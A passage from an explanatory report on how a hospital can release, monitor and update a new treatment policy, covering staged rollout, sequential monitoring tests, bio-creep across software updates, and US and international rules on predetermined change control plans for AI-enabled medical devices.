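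If an analyst fits a straight line to three years of data with the same number of records each year, the forecast for the fourth year has seven times the variance of the three-year average, so it needs seven times as many records to be equally precise. The forecast also assumes a smooth trend, which fails when the change is abrupt. If a hospital merges with another or changes its discharge rules, the earlier trend is of little use for predicting what follows, and the hospital should restart its evaluation with new records.

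### Releasing the policy in stages

The hospital can run a new policy on current cases without acting on its recommendations. This practice, called shadow deployment, reveals missing inputs and shows how often the policy would depart from the baseline. But it can't show what would happen to patients if staff followed the recommendations, so the hospital still needs the safety test.

The next stage is to apply the new policy to a random share s of patients. As with the mixtures described earlier, the lower bound for this stage is s times the bound L for a full release. If L is negative, the largest share that the tolerance allows is therefore

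s = ζ / |L|.

From 1,000 records in version A, the hospital earlier calculated an L of about −0.015 and had to keep its baseline, but it could still apply the new policy to about two-thirds of its patients. It could start with a smaller share, which also protects against problems that the bound doesn't cover, such as overworked nurses. The patients who remain on the baseline provide a comparison under the same conditions, so a change in the population affects both groups alike. The nurses' workload will still be lower than after a full release, so each increase in s tests again whether the service can cope.

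The hospital should keep some patients on the baseline even after a full release. Otherwise, no high-risk patient in version A would receive standard follow-up, and the hospital could never learn from new records that standard follow-up had become the better choice. If the new policy's gain is 0.02, keeping a random 5 percent of patients on the baseline leads to about one additional readmission per 1,000 patients. The hospital also has to keep the baseline in working order, because it can't go back to a procedure that its staff no longer know.

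### Monitoring tests that staff can read at any time

Once the policy is in use, staff will want to check its results every month. With an ordinary confidence bound, these repeated checks would eventually produce a false alarm.

One solution is to allow each check a smaller chance of error, so that the total never exceeds δ. Conservative UCB does this when it calculates its intervals. After s trials of an action, the allowance for error is proportional to 1/s³, and the sum of these allowances stays finite however long the algorithm runs. This makes the intervals wider. For 1,000 outcomes between 0 and 1 and δ at 0.05, the simplest formula that Wu and colleagues give produces an interval of about ±0.11 around the average, compared with ±0.04 for a Hoeffding interval that the analyst may read only once. The betting tests described earlier also limit the total chance of error, but are less conservative.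 For monitoring, the sceptic bets against the claim that the policy is still within its tolerance, and staff raise an alarm when the sceptic's wealth reaches 1/δ.

Before release, the hospital keeps the baseline unless it has enough evidence for the new policy, but with an alarm of this kind it keeps the new policy until it has evidence of harm. Collecting that evidence can take a long time. Suppose the hospital keeps 10 percent of its patients on the baseline, which has a success rate of 80 percent, and the new policy's rate drops to 75 percent. If the hospital compares the two groups' overall rates, it needs about 7,000 patients in total, or seven years of discharges, for an 80 percent chance of showing at δ = 0.05 that the loss exceeds the tolerance of 0.01. A test whose results staff can check at any time needs more patients.

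A small hospital therefore shouldn't rely on an alarm alone. It could also require the policy to qualify again at fixed intervals, and return to the baseline if recent records no longer give a lower bound above −ζ. Keeping the new policy would then require continued evidence that it meets this standard, so a good policy may fail for lack of data. Pooling results with other hospitals that use the same policy would provide more data for both the alarm and the repeated qualification test.

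These numbers are relevant to a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which the US FDA (2026) published in August 2026. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the range of evidence the agency is considering, from tests on old patient data through shadow deployment to a randomised study. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That exchange is reasonable for a widely used device whose errors appear within days, but poor for rare or slow harms, which monitoring may take years to detect.

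### Losses that add up over updates

Guaranteeing each update separately does not guarantee the whole series. If a hospital updates its policy ten times and allows each version to be 0.01 worse than its predecessor, the success rate can fall by 0.10 without any update exceeding its tolerance. The chance of a mistaken approval also grows with the number of tests. If ten policies that exceed the tolerance are each tested independently at δ = 0.05, the probability that at least one passes is about 0.40.

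Drug researchers call the gradual decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied whether the same thing could happen to diagnostic software, which is much easier to update than a drug.

The simulated software was judged on sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A new version was acceptable if it was no more than 0.05 worse than the reference version on either measure and better on at least one. The reference version was then varied.

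In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed versions that were each 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In another, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the averages over 50 runs.

| Reference for each new version | Steady decline, final specificity | Rise and fall, average specificity | Rise and fall, final specificity |
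|---|---|---|---|
| Last approved version | 0.719 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| Original version | 0.778 | 0.765 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| No updates allowed | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.697 |

When performance declined steadily, comparing each new version with the last approved one led to bio-creep, in which small permitted losses add up. The final version's specificity was 0.068 lower than the original's, more than the 0.05 margin, and its sensitivity fell by a similar amount. Comparing each version with the original prevented this. But when performance rose and fell, that rule let the manufacturer give up most of a later improvement, because a version much worse than the current one could still be acceptable compared with the original.

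The original baseline is therefore the right reference for a promise never to do worse than the policy the organisation started with. An organisation that also wants to keep its later gains should follow the third row and compare each candidate with every version it has approved. Feng and colleagues test a candidate against the approved versions from the oldest to the newest and stop at the first failure. Like other fixed-order tests, this procedure doesn't require dividing the error allowance among the comparisons.

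Testing many candidates requires a limit on errors across all of them. One rule from Feng and colleagues keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of about 15 rounds. This is weaker than a permanent guarantee, since 150 rounds could still produce about two bad approvals. But under a permanent limit, the tests would have to become so strict that almost nothing passed. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

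This cautious rule also performed worse on average when the software improved quickly. In a simulation where both measures could rise by four percentage points in each round, average specificity over 20 rounds was 0.753 under the rule and 0.790 when the manufacturer could release everything. By the end, specificity was almost the same in both cases.

The rule worked badly when the ranking of the versions kept changing. Its final specificity was 0.632, compared with 0.772 for the original software, because bad versions looked better in some periods. Feng and colleagues advise checking that comparisons between versions are reasonably stable before using the rule. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem by studying approval rules for populations that change. Both papers judge updates by their measured performance,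 and the 2019 study explicitly excludes software that chooses treatments. A hospital that updates a treatment policy must also estimate outcomes for actions it didn't take, so it should expect to need more data than these simulations used.

### US rules on planned changes

The 2019 study responded to an FDA proposal to let manufacturers update medical software under a plan the agency had approved in advance. Congress put such plans into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that is consistent with an approved "predetermined change control plan". The device must be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes the planned changes. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements and notification requirements for when the device doesn't work as intended.

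The law partly protects against bio-creep. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version of the predicate that the FDA originally cleared or approved, so a chain of planned updates can't lower the standard for the next device. But this rule doesn't specify which version manufacturers must use when they test their own updates, and the law sets no tolerance or failure probability.

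The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives more detail for devices that use AI. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. It also explains which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed final guidance for medical devices in general as planned.

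Regulators elsewhere are also moving towards such plans. On 6 August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published principles for them, covering only software. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that planned changes must stay within the software's original intended use, and that a change to the plan itself will usually need fresh authorisation. The forum also stresses version control, so that manufacturers and regulators know which version was authorised. An organisation needs the same information to compare an update with its original baseline.

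Updates are harder to detect in medical devices that use generative AI, because many rely on another company's general-purpose model. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor that underlying model as well as their own, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper is not guidance and sets no requirements. A hospital can treat any change to the underlying model as a new policy and compare that policy with the original baseline before using it.
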